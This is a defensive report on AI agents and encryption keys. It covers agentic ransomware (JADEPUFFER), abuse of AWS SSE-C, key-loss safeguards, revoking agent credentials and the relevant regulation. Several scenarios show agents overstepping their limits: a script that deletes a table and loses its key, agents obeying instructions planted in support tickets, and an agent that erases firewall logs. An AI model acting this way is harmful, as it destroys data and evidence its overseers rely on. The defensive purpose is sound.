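People still did part of the work. In *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, Clark told CyberScoop that a person had set up the operation, provided the servers and chosen the victim. The agent also used a database administrator's login obtained elsewhere, apparently in an earlier break-in. Brandefense's *Agentic Ransomware* (2026) cautions that the claim of an end-to-end agentic attack comes from a single vendor. In November, Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* described another ransomware attack as a hybrid, with the work split between a person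 and an agent.

Nobody outside the operation knows whether the attacker told the agent to save the key. Sysdig could not identify the model or see its instructions, according to Silicon Canals. Scholes (2026) reports in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* that Aaron Walton of the security company Expel blames an unskilled person who let the model encrypt a system without making sure it stored the keys. The security company NCC Group is less sure that it was a mistake and thinks the attack may have been a proof of concept, according to Campus Technology's *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help*.

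Walton's explanation is plausible, but it should not reassure companies much, because an honest employee can also ask an agent to encrypt something and forget to mention the key.

### Why nobody can guess the key

JADEPUFFER's ransom note claimed 256-bit encryption, but the database's function uses a 128-bit key unless someone changes the setting. This makes no practical difference to the victim. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, and a search has to cover half of them on average. At 10¹² tries a second, that takes

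2¹²⁷ / 10¹² ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁶ seconds ≈ 5 × 10¹⁸ years,

or almost 400 million times the age of the universe. A million such computers working together would still need about 5 × 10¹² years.

Guessing can work if the key was not really random. If a faulty generator can produce only 2⁴⁰ different keys, the same computer could try them all in about a second. Ransomware sometimes has such faults, and Halcyon (2026) found a weak random number generator in the Crytox program. Victims should therefore keep the encrypted files and have a specialist examine the program that encrypted them. In JADEPUFFER's case, Clark considers the key essentially random, so a shortcut is unlikely.

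### Codefinger

An attacker can encrypt a company's files without special software. Halcyon's *Abusing AWS Native Services* (2025) describes an attacker, Codefinger, who used SSE-C, a feature of Amazon's storage service, against two companies. SSE-C lets a customer send a key with each request. AWS encrypts the file with that key and then discards the key.

The attacker Codefinger used stolen credentials with read and write access to companies' files, and had AWS encrypt the files under a key that only Codefinger had. AWS logged an HMAC of the key, a short code that can't be used to recover the key. Codefinger also changed the storage settings so that AWS would delete the files within seven days. AWS had no flaw to fix in its systems, because the requests came with valid credentials.

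Codefinger kept the key and could have sold it. If an agent encrypted files with the same feature and then lost its key, neither the company nor AWS could read the files, because AWS does not keep a copy of the key.

AWS has since made SSE-C harder to misuse. In November 2025, AWS's *Amazon S3 adds new bucket-level setting to standardize encryption types* (2025) announced a setting that blocks SSE-C for a particular storage area, or "bucket". Since April 2026, SSE-C has been off by default in new general-purpose buckets everywhere except Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. AWS also turned it off for existing buckets in accounts that had no files encrypted this way. If an account had any such files, AWS left all its existing buckets unchanged, according to its *Default SSE-C setting for new buckets FAQ*.

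A company that once tried SSE-C on a single file may therefore still have it switched on everywhere. Its engineers should check, and deny the agent permission to change a bucket's encryption settings, because anyone with that permission can turn SSE-C back on. Even with SSE-C blocked, an agent can still download a file, encrypt it on its own server and upload the result.

### How a routine script could do the same

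None of these cases involved an agent that was trying to help, so the following is an inference. JADEPUFFER's script made a key in memory, encrypted a copy of the data, deleted the original and stopped. A script meant to protect old customer files or reduce the risk from a stolen backup would take much the same steps. If its author forgot to save the key, every command would still succeed, and the agent would report that it had encrypted the files.

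A company's agent has some advantages over JADEPUFFER's. Its engineers can give it careful instructions, review its script and provide a proper place to store keys. Newer models may also lose keys less often. But three ransomware programs can't show how often agents lose keys, because security researchers are more likely to publicise a dramatic failure than a script that worked. The possible loss is large enough to justify precautions that don't depend on the agent remembering to save the key.

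The defences below follow the order of events. They address whether the agent can use an unknown key, whether it can delete the readable data, whether another copy survives, and how soon somebody notices.

### Allow only registered keys

Agents should encrypt only under keys in the company's register. The tested encryption program can enforce this by accepting only the names of registered keys, not key values. For example, the agent asks the program to encrypt a file under "backups-2026-12", and the program gets a data key from the key management service.

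The engineers can also block features such as SSE-C that accept a key from anyone. They can't block every way of encrypting data, because most programming languages and many databases can do it. JADEPUFFER's agent used a function that came with the database.

### Decrypt before deleting

A decryption test would catch most of the mistakes described above, provided that it comes before anyone deletes the originals. It works as follows:

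1. The encryption program writes the ciphertext to a new file, leaves the original alone and records the original's hash.
2. The encryption program exits, which clears the key from its memory.
3. A separate program on another machine receives only the ciphertext and the name of the key. It gets the key, or has the data key unwrapped, through the key management service.
4. It decrypts the file and computes the hash of the result.
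5. If the two hashes match, the original becomes eligible for deletion after a waiting period. If they don't, the program alerts an engineer and nobody deletes anything.

The test passes only if

Hash(Decrypt(key from the service, ciphertext)) = Hash(original).

The second and third steps matter most. If JADEPUFFER's script had tested decryption while the key was still in memory, the test would have succeeded, and the key would have been lost moments later. A test on another machine would have failed because no key had been stored. The same kind of test would also have revealed that Sicarii's private key was missing.

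Having the key isn't always enough to recover the data. VECT 2.0, another ransomware program, splits files larger than 131 KB into four pieces and mishandles the nonces, values that decryption needs in addition to the key. This permanently damages those files, according to *Severe technical flaw discovered in VECT 2.0 ransomware makes decryption impossible*. An engineer who tested a program with a similar flaw on a one-page document would see it work and might then lose every large file.

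The test should therefore cover every file before it is deleted. If 1% of files are faulty and an engineer checks 20 at random, the chance of missing the fault is 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%. A program can decrypt everything overnight, though this takes computing time and the company has to store both copies for a while.

In the example company, the agent's backup job has permission to encrypt but not decrypt, so it can't run the test. The engineers would give the testing program permission to decrypt and a third program permission to delete. If the agent then wrote a faulty script, the company would have some useless ciphertext, but the originals would be intact.

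### Keep backups the agent can't change

When an agent needs to alter data in place, only a backup can undo damage to that data. Clark advises companies to keep offline or immutable copies of important AI models, and the same advice applies to a customer database. An offline copy is on a disk or tape with no connection to the network. An immutable copy stays online, but the storage service blocks any change or deletion until a set date.

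PocketOS lost access to its backups because they shared a volume with the original data. The history table that JADEPUFFER's agent deleted had the same weakness, since the login that could delete the data could also delete its history. Backups should be kept in a separate account, protected by credentials the agent can't read or replace.

The agent should not be able to delete backups, change their expiry rules, or overwrite a good backup by uploading a new file with the same name. Codefinger used an expiry rule, which makes the storage service delete the files, so forbidding the agent to delete them is not enough.

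An immutable backup can still contain useless data. If an agent encrypts a table on Monday and nobody notices, that night's backup will contain the ciphertext. The company has to keep backups for longer than it could take to notice the damage, or the last readable copy will expire first. Seven days of backups give little protection to a table that people open once a month.

The drawback of locking a backup is that nobody can remove a customer's record from it until the lock expires. The company should decide how long it needs the lock and avoid setting it for years just in case.

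### Watch for bulk encryption

An alert usually arrives after some of the damage is done, but it can let engineers stop an agent before it reaches the next table, and it leaves the company more options. Halcyon recommends detailed logging of storage operations so that engineers can spot bulk encryption or a changed expiry rule. Elastic's *Unusual AWS S3 Object Encryption with SSE-C* is a ready-made alert for the first time a user encrypts files in a given bucket with their own key, and it could have caught Codefinger early.

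It would have missed JADEPUFFER, whose agent worked inside a database. To catch that, the engineers need an alert when someone deletes a table or rewrites an unusual number of rows. A backup that suddenly grows from 4 GB to 12 GB is also worth investigating, because backup software can usually compress a customer database substantially before encrypting the backup, but it can't compress data that is already encrypted.

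An agent doing legitimate encryption will trigger some of these alerts. The engineers can announce encryption jobs in advance, naming the registered key, and treat any other bulk encryption as an emergency.

### A restore at the example company

Suppose an engineer gives the operations agent an hour's permission to rewrite the customer database and asks it to encrypt the delivery addresses in the orders table. The agent writes its own script instead of using the approved program. The script encrypts the entire table under a new key, deletes the original table and exits without saving the key. The database receives about 10 orders an hour, day and night.

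| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 02:00 | The nightly backup records the database |
| 13:00 | The agent's script encrypts the orders table and deletes the original |
| 13:05 | An alert reports the deleted table |
| 13:15 | An engineer suspends the agent and closes the online shop |
| 13:15 to 14:00 | The engineers look for the key and don't find it |
| 14:00 to 15:30 | They restore the 02:00 backup into a separate database |
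| 15:30 to 16:00 | They check the restored orders and copy the table into the live database |
| 16:00 | The shop reopens |

The engineers look for the key before restarting anything, because it may still be in the server's memory. They also search the script, its temporary files and the agent's saved session. Keys shouldn't normally be left in a transcript, but finding one there would let the engineers recover the data. If the search fails, they keep the encrypted table in case the key turns up later.

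The backup key is safe in the key management service, so this is an ordinary restore and nobody has to assemble the recovery shares. The company loses about 110 orders made in the 11 hours between 02:00 and 13:00, and the shop cannot take orders for three hours.

The finance manager can rebuild part of the missing data. The payment provider's records show who paid and how much, and the confirmation emails show what they bought. The engineers also have to compare the restored table with the rest of the database, which is 11 hours newer. The newer data may include a refund for an order missing from the restored table, or a new customer with no recorded purchases.

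More frequent backups would reduce the loss. If the company makes a backup every B hours and the damage happens at a random moment, it loses B/2 hours of data on average. The average loss is 12 hours with nightly backups and 30 minutes with hourly ones. Many databases can also keep a log of every change. If the engineers store that log where the agent can't access it, they can restore the 02:00 backup and replay the changes up to 12:59, which would recover nearly all of the 110 orders.

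The restore is harder if nobody notices the damage for a while. If the agent had encrypted a table of closed complaints at 13:00 on a Friday and nobody had tried to open it until 09:00 on Monday, the weekend's backups would contain only the encrypted version, and the engineers would need Friday's 02:00 backup. Restoring the whole database from that backup would lose 79 hours of orders, so they would copy back only the complaints table and lose at most 11 hours of changes to it.

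## Taking keys back from an agent

When the operations agent encrypted the orders table, an engineer suspended the agent ten minutes after the alert. Suspending an agent stops its program, but its credentials keep working. A thief may have copied them, the agent may have passed some to another agent, and several programs may share the same password. The engineers therefore also need to revoke the credentials, which means canceling them before they expire.

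### The procedure

The same six steps apply whether someone has taken over the agent, it is misbehaving, or the company no longer needs it:

1. Block the agent. Stop the authorization server, SPIRE and the secrets manager from issuing it anything new, and set the company's own services to refuse it. Disconnect its server from the network, but leave the server running.
2. Copy any decryption key that only the agent used, and test the copy by opening some data with it.
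3. Cancel the agent's own credentials.
4. Cancel the credentials it created or passed on.
5. Replace every shared secret it read, such as an API key that the website also uses.
6. Try each old credential and confirm that it fails.

Engineers block an agent from requesting new tokens before they cancel its current one, because otherwise it could get another within seconds. They also copy decryption keys before cancelling anything, because cancelling access can remove the only way to reach a key. For example, if a key's rules name only the agent's account, deleting that account leaves no one able to manage the key. Wiping the agent's server destroys any key saved there, and switching it off erases any key held only in memory.

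Cancelling a login is safer than destroying a decryption key. At worst, something stops working until an engineer issues a new login. Destroying a decryption key can make data permanently unreadable, so none of the six steps deletes one, even if it has leaked. The engineers re-encrypt the data with a new key before deleting the old one, as in a planned rotation.

Cancelling a credential can also destroy evidence. *The Credential That Should Have Expired* (2026), a practice scenario from the consultancy Synergetic Solutions, describes a fictional support agent that changes the records of 19 customers. The engineer who goes to cancel the agent's credential finds two with the same name. The account of a contractor who had left months before created the second one 11 days earlier. Cancelling both would stop the attack but might destroy a clue to who was behind it. The engineers should first save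 the logs and the details of each credential, which takes a few minutes.

Retiring an agent is less urgent, so the engineers can follow the order of a planned rotation and cancel the old secrets last. The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (2026), an article about GitGuardian's approach, recommends this order in every case, but it is too slow during an attack. According to Help Net Security, the FBI has reported that attackers using an AI tool went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours in some intrusions. If cancelling the payment key at once closes the example company's shop for 20 minutes, the company loses about three orders.

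The engineers should leave a retired agent's account disabled for a month or more before deleting it, in case a monthly job depends on it. They shouldn't give the retired agent's name to a new agent, because the logs would mix the two. They also shouldn't keep a copy of the retired agent's disk where other agents can read it. The old server copy in the company's backup account exposed four passwords and keys that way.

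### How a service learns of a cancellation

A cancellation has no effect until the service that accepts the credential learns of it.

Some services check with the issuer each time they receive a token. A cancelled token then fails at once, but every request has to wait for the issuer's reply, and the service can't check tokens if the issuer is down. To save time, a service may reuse each reply for, say, a minute, so a cancelled token can work for up to a minute longer.

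Other services accept self-contained tokens. Such a token includes its permissions, its expiry time and the issuer's signature, so a service can check it without contacting anyone. But this check doesn't show whether the issuer has cancelled the token, which may keep working until it expires, so short lifetimes are especially important for these tokens. The company can end access sooner at services it runs itself by setting them to refuse the agent by name. If the operations agent has delegated to the invoice agent, the block has to name both, because services check the block against a token's current actor.

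The third method is for the issuer to notify services. The OpenID Foundation's standard for this is the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), which Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, define for "human or robotic users". When the engineers block the operations agent, the authorization server could send the billing service a message like this, in simplified form:

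```
{
  "iss": "login.company.example",
  "aud": "billing.company.example",
  "sub_id": { "format": "opaque", "id": "operations-agent-session-52" },
  "events": {
    "session-revoked": {
      "event_timestamp": "10:04",
      "reason_admin": { "en": "Agent followed a planted instruction" }
    }
  }
}
```

The billing service should then end that session, even if the agent's token is valid for another ten minutes. Other CAEP messages report that a credential has changed, that a token's permissions are out of date, or that a user or device has become riskier.

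| Method | Longest delay after cancellation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Online check | None, or as long as the service remembers an answer | Depends on the issuer being available |
| Expiry | The rest of the token's lifetime | Nobody can shorten it from the issuer's side |
| CAEP message | Delivery time, usually short | Works only if the service receives the message and acts on it |

CAEP became final in August 2025, but operators can't assume that a particular service supports it. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum features but doesn't require a product to support every use it describes. Most of the credential types CAEP lists are for people, such as passwords, PINs, phones and passkeys. The list includes certificates but not API keys, so a sender and receiver have to agree on how to report a cancelled API key. Engineers should ask each vendor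 which messages its service acts on, and then test one of those messages.

### Vault's tree of leases

Cancelling what an agent passed on is easier if something has kept track of it. HashiCorp Vault, the secrets manager, does this with a tree. When a program uses its Vault token to create another token, the new one becomes a child of the first. Vault also attaches a lease, a record with a time limit, to each temporary credential it creates. For the operations agent, the tree might look like this:

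```
operations agent's token
├── temporary database login         (lease)
├── temporary AWS access key         (lease)
└── invoice agent's token
    └── read-only database login     (lease)
```

HashiCorp's *Tokens* explains that when an engineer cancels a token, Vault also cancels every token descended from it. An agent therefore can't keep its access by creating more tokens. According to HashiCorp's *Lease, renew, and revoke*, Vault also deletes a temporary AWS key from AWS itself as soon as someone cancels the key's lease. An engineer can use one command to cancel every AWS key Vault has issued, which is useful if nobody knows which one leaked.

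The engineer can cancel a token without knowing its value, because Vault gives each token an accessor, a reference that can be used to cancel the token but not to log in. The company can record the accessor next to each agent's job. The agent shouldn't be able to list accessors or cancel other tokens, because with those permissions it could shut out every program that uses Vault.

Several things fall outside the tree:

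- Orphan tokens have no parent. Vault creates one whenever a program logs in by a method other than an existing token, so if the invoice agent logged in for itself, cancelling the operations agent's token won't affect it.
- Batch tokens are self-contained, and nobody can cancel one individually. A batch token with a parent stops working when someone cancels the parent, but an orphan batch token lasts until it expires.
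- Stored secrets, such as the payment API key, have no lease. Vault can stop the agent from reading the key again, but the payment provider will still accept any copy.
- Credentials that the agent created directly at another service are unknown to Vault.

An engineer can also leave some tokens in the tree active by mistake. HashiCorp's *token revoke* describes an option that revokes only the chosen token and leaves its child tokens active as orphans.

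A strict tree can cancel too much if two people or agents rely on the same helper. If the finance manager also used the invoice agent directly, she would lose access to it when the engineers cancelled the operations agent, even though nobody had withdrawn her permission. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a research proposal for cancelling one link in a network of delegations while keeping the shared agent's access as long as another valid route to it remains.

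Vault's error messages help with the last step of the procedure. A cancelled token produces both "invalid token" and "permission denied", whereas a working token without the right permission produces only "permission denied". A tester who sees only "permission denied" may therefore have a token that still works. The tester also has to send the request from a machine that could normally use the credential, because a request from the disconnected server would fail even if the credential were still valid.

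### Salesloft Drift

In August 2025, attackers stole data from many companies through Drift, an AI chat product that companies put on their websites. Drift's owner, Salesloft, stored tokens that let Drift connect to customers' other systems, such as Salesforce, where companies keep sales and support records. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

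The attackers didn't need to mislead the AI. According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, they got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June, then into Drift's systems on AWS, where they took the customers' OAuth tokens. The main dates were:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March | Intrusion begins |
| 8 August | First known theft from customers' Salesforce accounts |
| 17 August | Attackers copy Cloudflare's support cases |
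| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce cancel all of Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| 23 August | Cloudflare learns that the attack affected it |
| 28 August | Google warns that every token connected to Drift may be compromised |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |

The mass cancellation came 12 days after the first known theft. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, found that the thefts continued until at least 18 August, so the cancellation may have come after most of the damage. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, reports that the attackers copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes, three days before the cancellation.

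Cancelling Drift's tokens also did not invalidate the secrets in the stolen data, which the attackers were after. Larsen and colleagues saw them search it for AWS keys, passwords and tokens for the data service Snowflake. Cloudflare searched its own stolen support cases and found 104 of its API tokens, mostly the kind customers paste into a support request. It replaced all of them, though it saw no sign of misuse. It also disconnected every outside service from Salesforce and reconnected each with new secrets.

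Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens centrally, but not the API keys that some customers had given Drift for other services. Those customers had to cancel each key at the service that issued it. Salesloft issued advice on customer-managed connections on 27 August, a week after the mass cancellation, according to PagerDuty's *Salesloft Drift Data Breach* (2025). Customers also had to search their logs and replace any secrets in the stolen records. Workday checked which of its vendors used Drift, because a company could be exposed through a supplier.

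An operator that rents an agent from a vendor should list every token and key the vendor has, with instructions for cancelling each one without the vendor's help. The vendor may be slow to notice a theft and may at first underestimate the damage. Salesloft initially told customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce that the attack had not affected them.

### Why old secrets still work

Many leaked credentials remain usable for years. GitGuardian retested secrets that it had found on public GitHub and confirmed as working in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and more than 64% in January 2026.

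This is vendor data, and GitGuardian doesn't give the size of the set. The test also covers only secrets that GitGuardian can check automatically, and the company estimates that about 10% of working secrets give access to little of value. Still, retesting one set is a sensible method, and Truffle Security's separate search points to the same conclusion.

The decline between the two tests is slow. If the share of working secrets fell from 70% to 64% in a year and kept falling at the same relative rate, it would halve in

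ln 2 / ln(70/64) ≈ 7.7 years.

Owners often hesitate to take a key back because they don't know what will break. GitGuardian points out that one key may be in build systems, several code projects and software packages, and that other teams or vendors may use it too. The Hacker News article adds that the security engineer who discovers a leak usually can't tell which services need the key, while the developer who knows is busy with other work. An alert that gives only a file name and a type of secret is easy to put off, since leaving the key alone breaks nothing that day.

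GitGuardian also found credentials that still worked after their owners had closed public access to the place where they leaked, and some of those owners may have thought this fixed the leak. A register that names each key's owner and purpose removes much of the investigation, but someone still has to cancel the key.

### Emergency accounts

The engineers can't cancel an agent's keys if they can't log in. An emergency account is a highly privileged account that people keep for when normal access fails. Microsoft advises customers of Entra, its login service for organisations, to have at least two. Normal access can fail because a phone network is down or the last administrator has left. It can also fail if administrators need approval to activate their rights, but only active administrators can approve and none is active.

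Microsoft recommends that emergency accounts belong to no single employee and use a different login method from the normal administrator accounts. If administrators usually approve logins on their phones, the emergency accounts could use passkeys on small hardware devices kept in separate fireproof safes. The accounts need permanent privileges and should be exempt from login rules that might block them. Microsoft also permits a separate emergency account for each administrator, which makes it clearer who used an account.

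The example company could keep one device in the office safe, which the engineers and the finance manager can open, and give the other to the managing director. Both devices need written instructions, because the person who opens the safe may never have suspended an agent.

No agent should be able to change the emergency accounts, read their credentials or turn off their alerts. People may need these accounts to stop the agent, and an attacker who controlled it would want to disable them first. Even a well-meaning agent could remove them if someone asked it to delete accounts that nobody has used for 90 days, because emergency accounts are rarely used. The accounts also shouldn't depend on anything the agent runs, such as a secrets manager it can seal.

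Microsoft wants an alert every time an emergency access account is used, and a test of these accounts at least every 90 days and after staff changes. The test includes logging in, doing an administrative task, checking that the alert arrives and reviewing who may open the safe that holds the credentials. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* warns that a company that skips these tests may discover during a crisis that the credentials have expired.

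In Vault, the people who hold key shares can serve a similar purpose, because enough of them together can authorize a new root token. HashiCorp advises revoking that token as soon as the work is done and having more than one person watch the screen while it is active.

### A timed drill

The example company can test the procedure and an emergency account in the same hour. One engineer plans the drill. Without telling the other engineer, the planner puts a test decryption key on the agent's server, encrypts a file with it, and uses the agent's login to create a spare database account. The planner then stays out of the drill, as if on holiday. During the drill, nobody may use a normal administrator login.

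| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The absent engineer's note says the operations agent is following instructions from a support ticket |
| 10:02 | The engineer on duty takes charge, and the finance manager starts writing down each decision |
| 10:06 | The engineer opens the safe and logs in with the emergency account |
| 10:09 | The engineer stops new tokens for the agent and disconnects its server |
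| 10:11 | The company's services start refusing both the operations agent and the invoice agent |
| 10:20 | The engineer copies the test key and opens the test file on another machine |
| 10:25 | The engineer saves the logs and cancels the agent's credentials |
| 10:32 | The engineer finds the spare database account in the logs and cancels it |
| 10:45 | The finance manager orders a new payment key, the engineer installs and tests it, and they cancel the old one |
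| 11:00 | The engineer finishes trying the old credentials |

They replace the payment key because the agent could read it before the company installed the broker, so old transcripts may contain it.

If a thief had copied the agent's 15-minute token and was reading ten customer records a second, they could have read 6,600 records before the services began refusing the agent at 10:11. If the company had instead waited for the tokens to expire, the last one could have lasted until 10:24, long enough for the thief to read 14,400 records. Opening the safe and logging in took six of the first 11 minutes, so moving the safe closer to the engineers' desks would save more time than typing faster.

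The company should decide before the drill what counts as failure:

| Failure | Result in this drill |
|---|---|
| Any old credential still works at 11:00 | Failed: the payment provider accepts a key that the company replaced long ago |
| Nobody can open the test file without the agent's server | Passed |
| A credential the agent created survives | Passed |
| Anyone needs help from the agent or the absent engineer | Passed |
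| Nobody sees the emergency account's alert within 15 minutes | Failed: the alert went to an inbox that only the operations agent reads |
| The notes and logs don't show who did what | Passed |

If an old key still works, that is a failure even if every other step went well, because a thief needs only one key. A short outage doesn't count as a failure if someone chose it knowingly. The finance manager should cancel the old payment key the same day, and the engineer should then try it once more to confirm that it no longer works. The emergency alert should go to at least two people's phones, and they can test it again before the next drill.

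## Custody rules for companies that run AI agents

The example company chose to hold its drill, and it set its own tests for failure. Banks, card processors and investment advisers have less choice, because existing rules cover the keys they use or the assets those keys control. These rules rarely mention agents, so applying them to agents takes some interpretation.

### Rules already in force

Card companies require businesses that handle card data, by contract, to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). WithPCI's *3.7.6 Split knowledge and dual control for manual key management operations* reproduces the standard's rule for staff who handle an unencrypted key by hand. They must do this "using split knowledge and dual control", so that nobody knows the whole key and no single person can complete the operation, and cutting a key into two halves does not satisfy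 the rule.

The rule applies to operations "performed by personnel", and an agent isn't personnel. If an agent uses a key management service to create a key, the rule doesn't apply, which is reasonable because nobody handles the plain key. The literal wording also doesn't cover an agent that generates a key in a file on its own server, but doing so defeats the rule's stated objective that plain keys "cannot be known by anyone". Another requirement, in WithPCI's *3.6.1.3 Access to cleartext cryptographic key components*, limits access to the fewest custodians necessary. An assessor could reasonably fail a company whose agent can read a key it doesn't need. The example company probably avoids all these rules if its payment provider stores the card numbers.

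The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) binds financial firms, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) sets out the details. Firms must manage keys throughout their lives, including backup and retrieval, protect them against loss, and have "methods to replace the cryptographic keys in the case of loss". A bank could let an agent use a key, or even store one, and still comply. But the bank would almost certainly be in breach if its agent encrypted the backups under a key that only the agent had, as the example company's did. Being able to replace the key wouldn't help, since a new key can't open the old backups.

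DORA also requires firms to be able to identify each person and system that accesses their information, and to limit shared accounts as far as possible. A bank that gave its agent an employee's login would find it hard to meet either requirement.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) custody rule regulates who keeps clients' assets, whatever key controls them. It applies to investment advisers and "generally requires a qualified custodian to maintain" client funds and securities, according to The Defiant's *SEC Crypto Custody Rewrite Enters White House Review* (2026). The white paper *Custody Rule Modernization Model Framework* (2025) explains that qualified custodians include banks and broker-dealers. An AI agent is neither, so an adviser who let one keep the only key to clients' crypto securities would be in breach. A bank acting as custodian could still use an agent internally.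 The rule does not cover an agent such as TEE_HEE, which had its own wallet and no clients.

The white paper adds that the SEC's authority over crypto assets is not clearly defined, so some assets may fall outside it too. The rule may also change. The SEC sent a proposed rewrite to the White House for review on 25 August 2026, with a target date of October. The text was not yet public when Paul Hastings' *SEC Submits Custody Rule Amendments* (2026) described the proposal.

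The EU AI Act's rules on oversight and logs cover only "high-risk" AI systems. After an amendment this summer, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are running, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. People must be able to stop them safely, for example with a stop button, and the systems must be able to log events automatically. Companies that use high-risk systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*.

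The operations agent probably falls outside these rules, because running backups and issuing refunds are not among the high-risk uses. The rules would cover it if the company also used it to rank job applicants. Even then, the company could comply and still lose its data, because an engineer who stops the agent has overseen it, even if the agent has the only copy of a decryption key. A regulator might argue that leaving the data unreadable isn't the "safe state" that *Article 14* requires, but no court can have tested that argument yet.

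Six months of logs is also short for investigating a stolen key. The US board that reviewed the Storm-0558 attack recommended keeping access logs for at least two years after a signing key expires. Companies have little official detail on how to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

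### What official bodies advise about agents

The most detailed official advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other cyber agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand. It has no legal force of its own, and CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, which co-wrote it, calls its contents recommendations. A court or an insurer could still use it to judge whether a company took reasonable care.

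The agencies recommend keeping a register of agents and their keys, and denying access to anything not on it. They also advise companies to prevent agents from changing their own permissions or writing to logs, and to hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This advice makes more sense as a starting point than as a permanent limit, which would rule out the operations agent because it decrypts customer records and issues refunds. The agencies recommend expanding an agent's access in stages. In the same document as the low-risk advice, they also recommend requiring human approval and agreement among several agents for high-stakes actions, safeguards that would be unnecessary if agents never took such actions.

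Singapore issued a model governance framework for agents in January 2026. Its cyber agency had already published an addendum on securing them, which covers agents that use a false identity, as Otsuka and colleagues report. Both are voluntary. In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* lists requirements that government agencies "must follow" and calls for human oversight and auditable logs, but it doesn't bind private companies.

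NIST has proposed control overlays that would adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI agents. As with NIST's project on agent identity, private companies would have to follow the overlays only if a contract or a regulator required it. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, has urged NIST to build on its existing standards and concentrate on what is new about agents, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy.

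### Five candidate rules

The same approach works for key custody. Five rules would address most of the failures described earlier, and each extends existing law or official advice.

| Candidate rule | Failure it addresses | Closest existing version |
|---|---|---|
| Every key has a named human owner | The example company's backup key, which no person knew about | NIST's advice on human sponsors |
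| No decryption key without a tested recovery copy | JADEPUFFER's discarded key | DORA's duties to back up keys and prevent their loss |
| No agent controls its own permissions or logs | An agent that writes a key policy naming only itself | The six agencies' guidance |
| Access ends within a set time | Drift's tokens, cancelled 12 days after the first known theft | DORA's duty to withdraw access "without undue delay" |
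| Notice when control of keys is lost | Salesloft's mistaken reassurance to some customers | Incident reporting under DORA and the EU AI Act |

### A named owner for every key

The example company has only about a dozen keys that last for months, so it can easily name an owner for each. Naming an owner for every 15-minute token would be impractical, so an owner should instead be responsible for the rule for issuing them.

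The main objection is that a name in a register proves little. The security company Cryptomathic notes that PCI DSS already requires key custodians to acknowledge their role, but people can sign the acknowledgment without thinking about it. Worse, a company might name a junior engineer so it has someone to blame when an agent misbehaves.

Both problems shrink if the rule requires the owner to be able to find the key, disable it and say what would stop working. If they can't, the company has to give them the necessary access or name a new owner who has it. Each owner also needs a deputy, because people resign and go on holiday.

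### A tested recovery copy

If the five people who hold shares of the example company's recovery key each spend half a day on a test twice a year, the rule takes five working days of staff time annually. The more serious objection is that a recovery copy attracts thieves and government demands.

Splitting the key among several independent holders keeps the risk of theft small. A recovery copy of the key rarely gives governments any new access, because a court can already order a company to hand over data that its staff or software can decrypt.

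The rule should exempt services that have promised that nobody at the company can read their users' data, provided they tell users that losing the key means losing the data. Keeping such data private was the central concern in the dispute over key escrow. The rule should also exempt data that a company intends to erase, such as the answers to a confidential survey.

Crypto wallets are harder to cover. The rule as written doesn't apply to wallet keys, which sign payments and don't decrypt anything. Anyone with a copy of a wallet's key can move the money, so a US broker-dealer that copies the key can't ensure that its control is exclusive, according to King & Spalding's *SEC Clarifies Broker-Dealer Custody Rules for Crypto Assets*. But if the only copy is lost, no one can move the money. Financial regulators would have to decide whether a key split among several people still counts as exclusive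 control.

The rule matters most just before someone deletes the readable originals, so a sensible version would require a decryption test first, done without the agent's help. For long-lived keys, people should also test the recovery copy before then.

### No control over its own permissions or logs

The six agencies give an example of what this rule would prevent. A malicious employee asks an update agent to install a security patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has broad access to files, so it does both and destroys the evidence.

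Keeping logs to which the agent can only add entries takes little work. Permission changes take more, because a person has to make or approve each one. Critics argue that human approval is too slow for software that works in seconds, or that people soon approve requests automatically. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that there is no evidence such oversight works.

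An agent rarely needs new permissions in a hurry, so delay is a weaker objection to requiring approval for them than to requiring approval for everything it does. The rule could also let an agent that notices an attack reduce its own access at once, while only a person could restore or extend it. The agent should not be free to remove anyone else's access, since that could lock people out of their own systems.

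Automatic approval is a harder problem. The agencies suggest having several agents approve moderate-risk actions, but two copies of the same model may well both follow the same planted instruction, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A company can instead test its human reviewers by occasionally sending them a harmless request that they should refuse. A reviewer who catches half of these requests has about a 3% chance (0.5⁵) of catching five in a row. If the reviewers do badly, the company should send them fewer requests or replace their judgement with a fixed limit.

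### A maximum time to cancel access

A fixed time limit would leave less room for argument than DORA's "without undue delay". In the example company's drill, its own services blocked the agent 11 minutes after the warning. A rule might allow 15 minutes to block an agent at services the company runs, and 24 hours to replace secrets at outside services.

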